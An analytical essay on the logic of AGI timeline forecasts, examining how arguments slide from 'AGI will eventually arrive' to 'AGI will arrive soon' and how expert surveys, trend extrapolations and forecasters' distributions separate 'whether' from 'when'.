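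The philosopher Patrick Suppes first proved a theorem that explains how this can happen, and Ernest Adams made it the basis of a logic for uncertain premises. A statement's uncertainty is the probability that it is false. Under the theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

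Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates the proof with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, if one premise has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7. The premises' uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.2, so the uncertainty of the pair is at most 0.3. Each further premise can add its own uncertainty to the total.

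Short arguments are therefore fairly safe. If two premises are each 99% probable, the conclusion is at least 98% probable. Adams and Levine point out, about a similar paradox, that very probable premises can lead to a very improbable conclusion only if there are many of them. In a lottery with a million tickets, for example, it is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it won't win, but not that no ticket will win.

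In the argument about AGI, the uncertainty of "AGI will not arrive in 2300" is the chance that it arrives in 2300. The chances for all 490 years add up to 89.8%. The first premise, that AGI will arrive by 2526, has an uncertainty of 0.7%, which brings the total to 90.5%, exactly the uncertainty of the conclusion. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the conclusion's uncertainty, but this argument reaches that limit because AGI can first arrive in only one year, so no two premises can be false together.

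In *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, Keefe (2021) doubts that adding up small uncertainties fully explains the sorites. The short version of the paradox has a single general premise, such as "one grain never matters", which people seem to believe without working through its instances. This is a good objection to a theory of vague words. But with dates, a forecaster can replace the general premise with a precise one, that AGI will not arrive in any year from 2037 to 2526. At a hazard of 1% a year, this premise has a probability of about 10%, and few people who expect AGI eventually would be tempted to believe it.

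Hardly anyone would argue through 490 steps, but a few larger ones have the same effect. "Within five centuries" (99% likely at a hazard of 1% a year) becomes "this century" (52%), then "in the next forty years" (33%), then "in the next ten" (9.5%).

### One gap at a time

Another slide counts the things that AI still can't do. Critics have sometimes named a permanent limit shortly before AI passed it. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. As 80,000 Hours recounts, GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently within a few months, and GPT-4 answered it easily. Episodes like this one suggest an argument:

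1. Researchers have closed most of the gaps that critics pointed out, usually within a few years.
2. Each remaining gap looks like one that they could also close within a few years.
3. Once they have closed all the gaps, there will be AGI.
4. So there will be AGI within a few years.

The step to the conclusion fails because each gap can be likely to close within a few years without all of them being likely to. Suppose ten gaps remain, and each has a 90% chance of closing by 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all ten close by then is 35%. If they share a cause, such as models being too small, they may close together, in which case the chance is 90%. Given only the 90% figures, Adams's theorem allows the chance to be as low as zero. There might also be gaps that no one has noticed yet.

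In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated an induction of this kind. Both want all AGI research to stop because it might kill everyone, but they disagreed about dates. Demski had put the chance of AI that could improve itself without limit at 50% or 60% within about five years. Benson-Tilsen gave the AI companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030. He suspected that people with short timelines were inferring from the growing number of tasks AI could do that it would also succeed at truly novel ones, and he asked what justified this induction.

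Demski began by comparing GPT-1's writing roughly to that of a child in elementary school, GPT-3's to a high-school student's and GPT-4's to an undergraduate's. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would be no coincidence, because the models had learned mostly from human writing. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

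He then argued that new training methods had already twice raised the limit on how capable models can become. A model that imitates text can at best do what people do in writing. A model trained on people's ratings can improve until people can no longer tell which answer is better. A model trained on problems with checkable answers can improve for as long as someone can check them, which may be far beyond human level.

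At one of Demski and Benson-Tilsen's live discussions, someone objected that Demski had a plausible fix for every shortcoming Benson-Tilsen raised but should expect others that nobody had thought of yet. Demski answered that the first problem people miss in AI safety might kill them, but AI developers have "infinite retries" because they can build another model when one falls short.

This is a good argument for the eventual claim if the number of moles is finite. It doesn't show how many rounds remain or how long each takes, so it doesn't establish a date. Demski estimated that AI companies find a major new approach about once every two years. At that pace, two more rounds would take four years and twenty would take forty. If AI sped up the research so that each round took a fifth less time than the one before, twenty rounds would take just under ten years.

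Demski also replied that AI might not have to overcome every shortcoming, because it only has to get good enough at research to take over that work. Near the end of the debate, he wrote that for this to happen before 2030, either one or two more changes in training would have to produce AI research assistants capable of major innovations, or larger models would have to do so before the money ran out around 2028. He wasn't sure that either was plausible, and lowered his probability to about 30%.

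In Benson-Tilsen's analogy, someone sees that the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two, to four, to eight, and predicts that a horse-drawn carriage will soon be able to pull a skyscraper. People did eventually build far more powerful vehicles, but they had to invent several new technologies first, and no one could have predicted when that would happen from the growing number of horses.

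Demski's own analogy was water rising against a dam. The water used to be under an inch deep and is now several feet deep, so someone who can't see exactly how high the dam is can still reasonably worry that the water will overflow soon. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water had risen because of a second dam upstream, which was now fully open. The water behind that dam was the supply of human writing, which AI companies could use up only once. Demski thought most of that water was still on its way, and that it might burst another dam by letting AI gather and apply everything human researchers already know.

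Later events favour Demski on one point. In 2025 both of them thought that models did badly at novel work, and when Demski asked for a proof of a new theorem, the model usually assumed what it was supposed to prove. Benson-Tilsen predicted that language models probably wouldn't invent many interesting mathematical concepts, or do insightful science on their own, in the next few years. 80,000 Hours reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, many of them decades old. This makes it much harder to maintain that such systems have almost no creativity, although solving old problems is not quite the same as inventing concepts or doing science independently.

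It is unclear how much people can infer about the remaining gaps each time one closes. Benson-Tilsen points out that when AI succeeds at a task that seemed to need general intelligence, people should conclude partly that AI is more general than they thought and partly that the task needed less generality. He adds that benchmarks mostly contain short tasks with a clear measure of success, so the gaps people can see closing may be the easier ones. Demski worries about the opposite mistake, in which people keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. Both mistakes are easier to avoid if people agree in advance which achievements would change their minds.

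### When a trend supplies the missing premise

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised this kind of optimism long before language models existed. He used the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that early success at a task shows that the rest will follow, as if climbing a hill meant that more climbing would lead to the sky.

The analogy combines two objections. The first is that the goal may be unreachable, as Dreyfus suspected was true of AI. Brains are good evidence against this, because they are physical systems with general intelligence. The second is that early progress doesn't show how much further there is to go, and the existence of brains isn't evidence against that.

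A measured trend can be, such as the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. If this length keeps doubling at a steady pace, then

time needed = doubling time × log₂(required length / current length)

Anyone who fills in the three numbers on the right has made a timing argument, because the formula includes a rate and a distance.

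*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from March 2026, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the required horizon is a working year (about 2,000 hours), it has to double 7.4 times. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, and at that rate the increase would take 4.3 years. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, which shortens the wait to 2.6 years, with a range of 2.1 to 3.2.

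Such an argument can turn out to be wrong within months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. Opus 4.6 reached half of that early in the year. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, AI had nearly mastered it. Both forecasts were too slow, and this could be checked because they gave figures and dates, unlike the claim that AI will master FrontierMath eventually.

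The trend also gives critics specific claims to dispute. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the doubling will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, takes up a large share of companies' computing power, but its median estimate for AGI is still only three years away. Metavert notes that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs METR had scored as successes turned out on review to be illegitimate, which inflates the longest horizons.

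It is harder to tell whether a working year of well-specified software tasks is the right required length. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Rob Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it are still odd experiments, such as a real café where an AI manager has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If messy work turns out to be much harder, the required length will be wrong and the calculated date will be too early.

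### How soon is "soon"?

Chalmers argued that superintelligence will arrive "before too long", which in his terms can mean several centuries. The economist Robin Hanson, in *When Is “Soon”?*, objects that Chalmers then worries about something much faster. In the form that Hanson attacks, the argument is roughly:

1. Superintelligence will arrive soon.
2. If superintelligence arrives soon, people may be unable to protect their interests.
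3. So people may be unable to protect their interests.

Premise 1 is plausible if "soon" means within centuries, and Premise 2 is plausible if "soon" means before laws and institutions can adapt. The conclusion follows only if "soon" means the same thing in both premises.

Hanson suggested that people could handle conflicts with intelligent machines the way older generations handle conflicts with younger ones, through contracts and other familiar arrangements. Chalmers replied that the machines would be vastly more powerful, so people might have little to offer them, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law.

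According to Hanson, this reply makes sense if a single machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world, a scenario known as "foom". It makes much less sense if history merely speeds up, so that the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000. Each generation would then still overlap with neighbours of roughly equal power. Hanson thinks this overlap, more than any agreement about values, kept such conflicts manageable in the past.

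Hanson seems right that "within centuries" is too weak to support the worry, but his comparison with past generations has a problem. If machine generations became very short, a great many of them would pass within one human lifetime, and people would face successors far more powerful than the generations next to their own. He answers with a thought experiment in which a few people from every generation have their brains preserved in plastic and are revived over the next thousand generations. He doubts that this would make conflict between generations unmanageable. But the revived people would be a tiny minority, whereas a fast transition to superintelligence might leave behind everyone alive.

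Hanson draws a more general rule from the dispute, which is that people should compare an event's timing with that of another process that matters, instead of predicting that the event will happen "soon". If a doctor tells a patient that cancer will kill them soon, what matters is whether it will do so before researchers find a cure, or before the patient's children grow up. The patient might not mind the cancer growing ten times as fast as expected if the search for a cure went a hundred times as fast.

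For AGI, the other process might be developing a method for controlling it. Suppose that at today's pace AGI is thirty years away and the method would take twenty. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, AGI arrives in three years and the method is ready in two, still in time. If AI speeds up only the work on AGI, AGI also arrives in three years, but that is too soon because the method won't be ready for another seventeen.

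### Inevitable, so why wait?

People who call superintelligence "inevitable" often leave out the date entirely. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, points out that the word covers the whole future, in which almost anything will happen. Even human extinction is inevitable on that timescale, because of thermodynamics. He warns against arguing that machines will probably be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, so people should build superintelligent AI today. In numbered form:

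1. Someone will build superintelligence eventually.
2. If something will happen eventually, people gain nothing by delaying it.
3. So people may as well build superintelligence now.

Premise 2 is false. Borretti compares it to reasoning that since he will die one day, he might as well die today. People who look both ways before crossing a road value delaying death, even though they can't avoid it forever.

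Borretti proposes replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. Calling AGI 5-inevitable is a claim about timing, which others can dispute. He denies that AGI is 5-inevitable or that superintelligence is 10-inevitable. By his count, effectively two companies are at the frontier, both in the same city. They must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, rely on a small group of people who move between companies, and have little political power to resist regulation. Nuclear weapons once looked much harder to contain, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them and even North Korea managed to build them.

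These are reasons to think that governments could stop AGI, not that it will arrive late. If "5-inevitable" means that AGI will arrive within five years whatever anyone does, someone who thinks governments could prevent it but probably won't could give AGI by 2031 a 90% probability and still agree with Borretti that it is not 5-inevitable.

His reasons are also stronger for small values of n than for large ones. 80,000 Hours reports that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen about tenfold every two years. If that continued, training a model that costs $10 billion today would cost about $100 million in four years and $1 million in eight, even without cheaper chips. Many more organisations could then afford it. Borretti concludes that people must prevent superintelligence from ever being built, but the industry's present concentration is little evidence that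 a ban could still work in fifty years.

Putting a number on "inevitable" is useful even to people who reject Borretti's conclusions. An executive who thinks superintelligence is bound to come may decide to build it first, and a safety researcher with the same belief may never consider trying to stop it. Either might think differently about a technology that was 100-inevitable but not 10-inevitable.

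### From "not soon" to "never"

People can also slide in the opposite direction:

1. AGI will not arrive in the next few years.
2. So it will never arrive, or at least it isn't worth thinking about yet.

Few people would conclude that they will never retire because they won't retire soon, but people can gradually come to reason this way about AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sorites paradox includes Edgington's "mañana paradox", in which someone has to do an unwelcome task, but doing it tomorrow always seems as good as doing it today. Someone who asks every January whether AGI will arrive that year has a similar problem. If AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't already arrived, "no" is the best guess every time and may be correct for decades. But the chance that it will be correct for 500 years in a row is only 0.7%, and someone who puts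 off thinking about AGI until the answer is "yes" will start too late.

Benson-Tilsen accepts the premise and rejects both conclusions. He thinks AGI is very unlikely by 2030, yet he wants a ban on developing it, because he considers it an atrocity to take even about a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone. His long timeline also leads him to recommend projects to reduce the risk that would take decades to produce results. He thinks people working on the risk neglect these projects because so many of them expect AGI within ten years.

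A milder version of the reverse slide moves from "nobody has shown that AGI is near" to "AGI is far away". Benson-Tilsen came close to this when he argued that general intelligence is probably a long way off because it probably requires several ideas that nobody has yet. Demski objected that the same reasoning would place the first bridge far in the future, even if engineers were already trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen closed by replying that people would need to have seen a proof of concept for the central parts of the bridge to predict success within a few years.

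That reply is a good reason not to be confident in an early date, but it doesn't establish a late one. Benson-Tilsen says that an uninformed person should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. If they spread it evenly over the next thousand years, the first decade gets 1%. If they give equal shares to the periods from 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years, the first decade gets 33%. An uninformed person could use either method, and choosing between them requires some view about distance or rate.

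Recent changes in mood show that a period of doubt may be weak evidence about AI itself. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines became popular after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, scepticism followed in 2025, and by early 2026 many experts were suddenly predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. AI had improved steadily throughout. Anyone who dismissed the subject in 2025 because the excitement had faded would have had to return to it within about a year.

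### A test for the missing premise

A simple way to detect a slide from "eventually" to "soon" is to imagine that AI is progressing at a tenth of its actual speed, or has ten times as far to go. If every premise of the argument would still be true, the argument can't establish an early date. For example, the brain would still be a machine, developers would still have unlimited retries, and superintelligence could still be inevitable. But an argument based on a measured trend would give a later date, because a doubling time of four months would become forty months.

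In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an argument that passes this test. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes humanity's passage into an age of powerful AI as inevitable, which by itself gives no date. His case for an early one begins "If the exponential continues". In that event, he writes, AI will surpass people at almost every task within a few years, and it "cannot possibly" take longer. Written out, the argument is:

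1. AI's abilities have been improving exponentially for about a decade.
2. They will continue to do so for the next few years.
3. At that rate, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.
4. So AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years.

Amodei acknowledges that premise 2, which is about the rate of progress, is not certain. He supports it with the record so far. For example, AI went in three years from struggling with elementary-school arithmetic to helping with unsolved mathematical problems. He also thinks progress will probably be faster than the exponential implies, because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. 80,000 Hours expects the main causes of recent progress to continue until at least 2028 and to run into limits around 2030.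 If that is right, premise 2 is fairly secure for the first half of Amodei's "few years" and less so afterward.

Premise 3 combines the rate of improvement with the distance left to cover, and "cannot possibly" is too strong for it. Amodei bases the exponential on improvements in essentially every cognitive skill that researchers can measure, but his conclusion is about essentially everything. If the skills that nobody measures well are improving more slowly, the exponential could continue for several years and still leave AI worse than people at some important kinds of work. But if those skills are on the same curve, with one doubling every four months, even a thousandfold error in the distance changes the date by only about three years.

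To get a probability from the argument, a reader also has to decide how likely the exponential is to continue. Someone who accepts premise 3 and gives premise 2 a 60% chance should give the conclusion at least a 60% chance. Amodei estimates a decent chance of powerful AI within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few, so he must think the exponential is very likely to continue.

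People can easily lose the condition when they summarise the argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted it in full, including the admission that it is not certain, but also said Amodei strongly believes the world "will" face such AI within a year or two. He had written that he was not assuming it would definitely come that soon.

Amodei's argument could fail in two ways. If the exponential continues until 2030 and AI is still worse than people at much of their work, premise 3 was false. If the exponential ends in 2027, premise 2 was false, and anyone who still expects AI to surpass people at everything will need a new estimate of the rate before they can give a date.

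## How experts and forecasters answer "whether" and "when"

Most dates people quote for AGI come from surveys, and most surveys ask only when it will arrive. A respondent who doubts that it will ever arrive often has no way to say so.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey to ask AI researchers for dates. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals responded. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers give it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. These forecasts don't account for progress since 2023, but Sarma and colleagues still treated the survey as the most recent large one of experts in early 2026.

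The survey provides very little evidence about whether advanced AI will eventually arrive, because respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". That assumption excludes wars and collapses, and perhaps a ban on AI research, if a respondent regards a ban as a negative disruption.

The other reason is that the statistical method gives no probability to "never". Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's pairs and then averaged the curves. A gamma distribution, like Patel's lognormal one, puts all of its probability on finite dates. Suppose someone answers 10% within ten years, 15% within twenty and 20% within fifty, because they think machines will probably never do everything. Their fitted curve still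 rises towards 100%, though perhaps only after many centuries. The combined forecast therefore has to approach 100% whatever the respondents believe. This has little effect on estimates for the next few decades, but it means the survey is not evidence that researchers are sure AGI will come.

### One event, two dates

Some participants answered a different question, about the "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Sarma and colleagues cite a 69-year gap between the forecast dates for the two milestones, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the two should arrive at about the same time. The gap was even larger in the two earlier surveys in the series.

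| Survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the gap. Grace and colleagues don't know what does, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about machine intelligence included the assumption that science continues undisrupted. And before respondents gave a date for full automation, they had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

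The missing assumption probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose researchers think machine intelligence is 85% likely by 2116 if science continues undisrupted. For their overall estimate to fall to 50%, they would have to think a major disruption was at least 41% likely, even if a disruption ruled out machine intelligence completely. It seems more likely that people expected a later date because they were thinking about the hardest job to automate.

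Changing the wording of the question also changed the dates, even when the milestone stayed the same. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for years, such as the year by which machine intelligence would be 50% likely, and the other half for probabilities, such as the chance that it would arrive within twenty years. Respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The two groups should have held much the same beliefs, because respondents were assigned to them at random.

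This 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement still seems real, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022. But someone with a complete timeline in mind would give the same date under either wording, so many respondents probably work out an answer only when asked, and the wording affects their answer.

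### Three months or six

Forecasters can also go wrong by paying too little attention to the date in the question. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers tested this in a forecasting tournament. In early 2012, some forecasters estimated the chance that the Assad regime in Syria would fall within three months, and others estimated the chance for six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. "Superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records in such tournaments, gave 15% and 24%.

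The ordinary forecasters' two answers are odd when put together. If the regime had a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six, then a regime that survived the first three months had only a 1 in 60 chance of falling in the next three. At a constant hazard rate, a 40% chance over three months becomes 64% over six. The superforecasters' 15% would become 28%, which is close to the 24% they gave.

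Daniel Kahneman had predicted this result. He expected people to replace the hard question with an easier one that has no date in it: whether the arguments for a fall outweigh those against it. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes the same pattern for windows of six and twelve months. The Syrian example is unusually extreme. In other cases, ordinary forecasters allowed for the length of the window, but not enough.

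These experiments were not about AI, but the same substitution would turn the eventual claim into a timing claim without any argument. Someone asked for the chance of AGI by 2035 might consider that brains are physical and that AI keeps overcoming its supposed limits, and answer 70%. If they would also have said 70% for 2060, their answer mostly reflects confidence that AGI will arrive eventually, rather than by 2035.

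Asking about a second date is enough to find out. Suppose the person gives 70% for 2035 and 72% for 2060. Their answers imply that if AGI doesn't arrive by 2035, it has only about a 7% chance of arriving in the following 25 years. A person might believe this because they expect growth in computing power to stop, but they should be able to give the reason. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent to consider three dates or three probabilities, which provides a safeguard against this mistake that single-date polls lack.

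### Surveys with a "never" box

A few surveys have let people reject the claim that advanced AI will eventually arrive. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) approached 549 experts in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. Respondents chose the years by which machines that can do most human professions would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, or ticked "never". In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when "we will achieve Superintelligence". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 whether they agreed that AGI "is inevitable", without defining AGI or mentioning a date.

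Müller and Bostrom also publish the results of a vote at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting.

| Year | Event | Answers against the eventual claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% "never" |
| 2012–13 | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 4% "never" reaches a 50% chance, 16.5% "never" reaches 90% |
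| 2016 | Superintelligence | 25% "never" |
| 2024 | AGI, undefined | 24% disagree that it is inevitable |

The percentages don't form a trend, because the events, the people and the questions all changed, and they also have different meanings. Müller and Bostrom's "never" boxes are the most informative, because each one is tied to a probability. Only seven people ticked "never" for 50%, which implies they saw a more than 50% chance that the event would never happen. The 28 who ticked it for 90% put that chance above 10%.

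Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers when they calculated their median dates, which were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The 2075 median therefore covers only people who thought the chance would eventually reach 90%. It would be later if the 28 who answered "never" were counted as later than any date. Like Grace and colleagues, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume no major disruption to science, so the share answering "never" doesn't reflect the risk that war or collapse would prevent advanced AI.

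Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In an earlier question about research approaches, about 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Unless many of them skipped the question about dates, more than 20 of them ruled out every method and then gave a year by which machines would have a 50% chance of succeeding.

Etzioni's poll asked people to pick one of four answers about when superintelligence would arrive, without giving probabilities. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Someone who thought superintelligence had a 40% chance of arriving within 25 years, a 50% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving would presumably have picked "more than 25 years". The poll therefore can't show that anyone thought early superintelligence was very unlikely.

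Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and published the results as evidence that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the headline could equally have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also pointed out that the poll had no question about threats, that Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" and was worried, and that Bostrom's case for concern didn't depend on superintelligence being close. They were right that Etzioni had used beliefs about when superintelligence will arrive to answer whether it is a threat. Their own headline slightly overstates the result, because expecting superintelligence after 2041 is weaker than thinking it inevitable.

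The word "inevitable" also makes the 2024 survey result hard to interpret. In that survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. A researcher who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving some day could reasonably have chosen any of the three answers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who called AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Some of them may have reasoned that there is no point in delaying what is bound to happen, which is reasoning Borretti warns against. But general enthusiasm for AI could equally explain the correlation.

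### A question about method

A 2025 survey by the AAAI is often quoted against short timelines. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 475 people took part and that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That percentage may be based on fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer. For example, only 36% answered the questions on the theme of the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*.

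The 76% result is about one route to AGI, scaling. Someone could give scaling a 20% chance of working and some newer approach a 75% chance, and so be 95% confident that AGI will arrive. If they expect the new approach to appear in 2029, their timeline may be shorter than that of a colleague who thinks scaling will work but will take until 2060. Inferring a late date from the 76% requires a further assumption about how long new approaches take to find, which Demski, in his debate with Benson-Tilsen, estimated at about two years each. Inferring "never" requires assuming that researchers will find no new approach.

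### Asking "whether" first

Interviews give researchers room to answer "whether" and "when" separately. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself recursively, but disagreed about when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

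A questionnaire can also separate "whether" from "when". *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, asks whether AI will lead to machines that can do all types of jobs as well as people, and asks only those who answer "will" when this will happen. The weakness of the design is that its last option, "more than 20 years", groups 2050 with 2500.

The most useful recent example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. Its members spend longer on their answers than most survey respondents do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median time of 44 minutes per survey in the first three rounds.

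The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey round of April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. They then gave the year this would happen, assuming it does.

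The median expert put the probability at 80%. Supposing that it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast:

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065. The institute's heading for the result gives 2050 as the median forecast and leaves out the condition. Someone who reads only the heading will probably think that experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050, when the figure is nearer 40%.

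The 80% covers only the years to 2100, so it still isn't the probability that AGI will ever arrive. Olav, who is 95% sure that AGI will come, would have to answer about 41%. The experts' remaining 20% includes the possibilities that AGI arrives later, for example in 2130, that it never arrives, and that it exists but the panel can't agree that it does.

The panel's dates may also be too late. In the same round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, but at the four-month doubling time that 80,000 Hours reports, AI would get from 3.1 hours to eight in less than six months. This is a reason to suspect that the experts adjust slowly, though it does not show that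 their AGI dates are wrong by a similar factor, since their definition of AGI covers every kind of office work.

### Two broad distributions

Individual forecasters sometimes publish a whole probability distribution, which is more informative than any survey answer. In his Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares his distribution with Daniel Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027* and is well known for short timelines.

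| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 80% interval | 2027 to after 2050 | 3 to 100 years from early 2026 |

Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. His median is 2030 and Ord's is 2038. Some of that gap may come from their different milestones, because AI could match top experts some time before it doubles the rate of progress. Each man's median also lies inside the other's interval, though Kokotajlo's is close to the early end of Ord's. Someone who compared only the medians would overestimate how much the two disagree.

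Ord also divides Kokotajlo's probability among American presidential terms, with 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. If the current term ends without the milestone, the chance for the next term becomes 35/72, or 49%. If that term also ends without it, the chance for the one after is 13/37, or 35%. The chance for each term, given that the milestone hasn't arrived before it, therefore rises and then falls, so Kokotajlo's confidence in an early date should weaken considerably if nothing has happened by January 2033.

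Both intervals have an upper end, so neither forecaster can put more than a 10% chance on advanced AI never arriving. But Ord's published median and interval would be the same whether the last 10% of his probability were entirely on the twenty-second century and beyond or entirely on "never".

### Forty-five years in five

Beliefs about when AGI will arrive can change quickly. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to a graph by 80,000 Hours that Ord cites. Grace and colleagues give a Metaculus median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The date can also move later, and *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) puts it at July 2033 as of February 2026.

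The shift in these dates didn't require a change in the probability that AGI ever arrives. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that AGI never arrives and assumes a constant hazard in the cases where it does. A median wait of 50 years requires a hazard of 1.5% a year, and a median wait of 5 years requires 15%. The probability that AGI ever arrives is 95% in both cases, even though the median wait differs tenfold. An earlier arrival leaves less time for a catastrophe to come first, but this should raise the probability by a few points at most.

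It is harder to tell whether people's confidence in the eventual claim stayed the same, because a median date doesn't measure it. The closest thing to a comparison comes from superforecasters. In a 2022 tournament, about thirty of them gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. The superforecasters on the 2026 panel gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and a median date of 2047 if it arrives by then, which implies at least a 40% chance by 2050. The probability for 2050 roughly doubled, while the probability for 2100 rose by only five points.

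That is what one would expect if people had come to think AGI will arrive sooner without becoming much surer that it will arrive at all. But the evidence is thin. The two questions used different tests for AGI, and the superforecasters were not all the same people. The experts in the 2022 tournament, at most fifteen of whom answered, had already given figures of 46% and 85%, slightly higher than those the experts gave in 2026.

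## Policy and research conclusions that need only the eventual claim

A policy that depends only on the claim that AGI will eventually arrive can stay the same when forecasts of the date change, unlike a policy that depends on the date.

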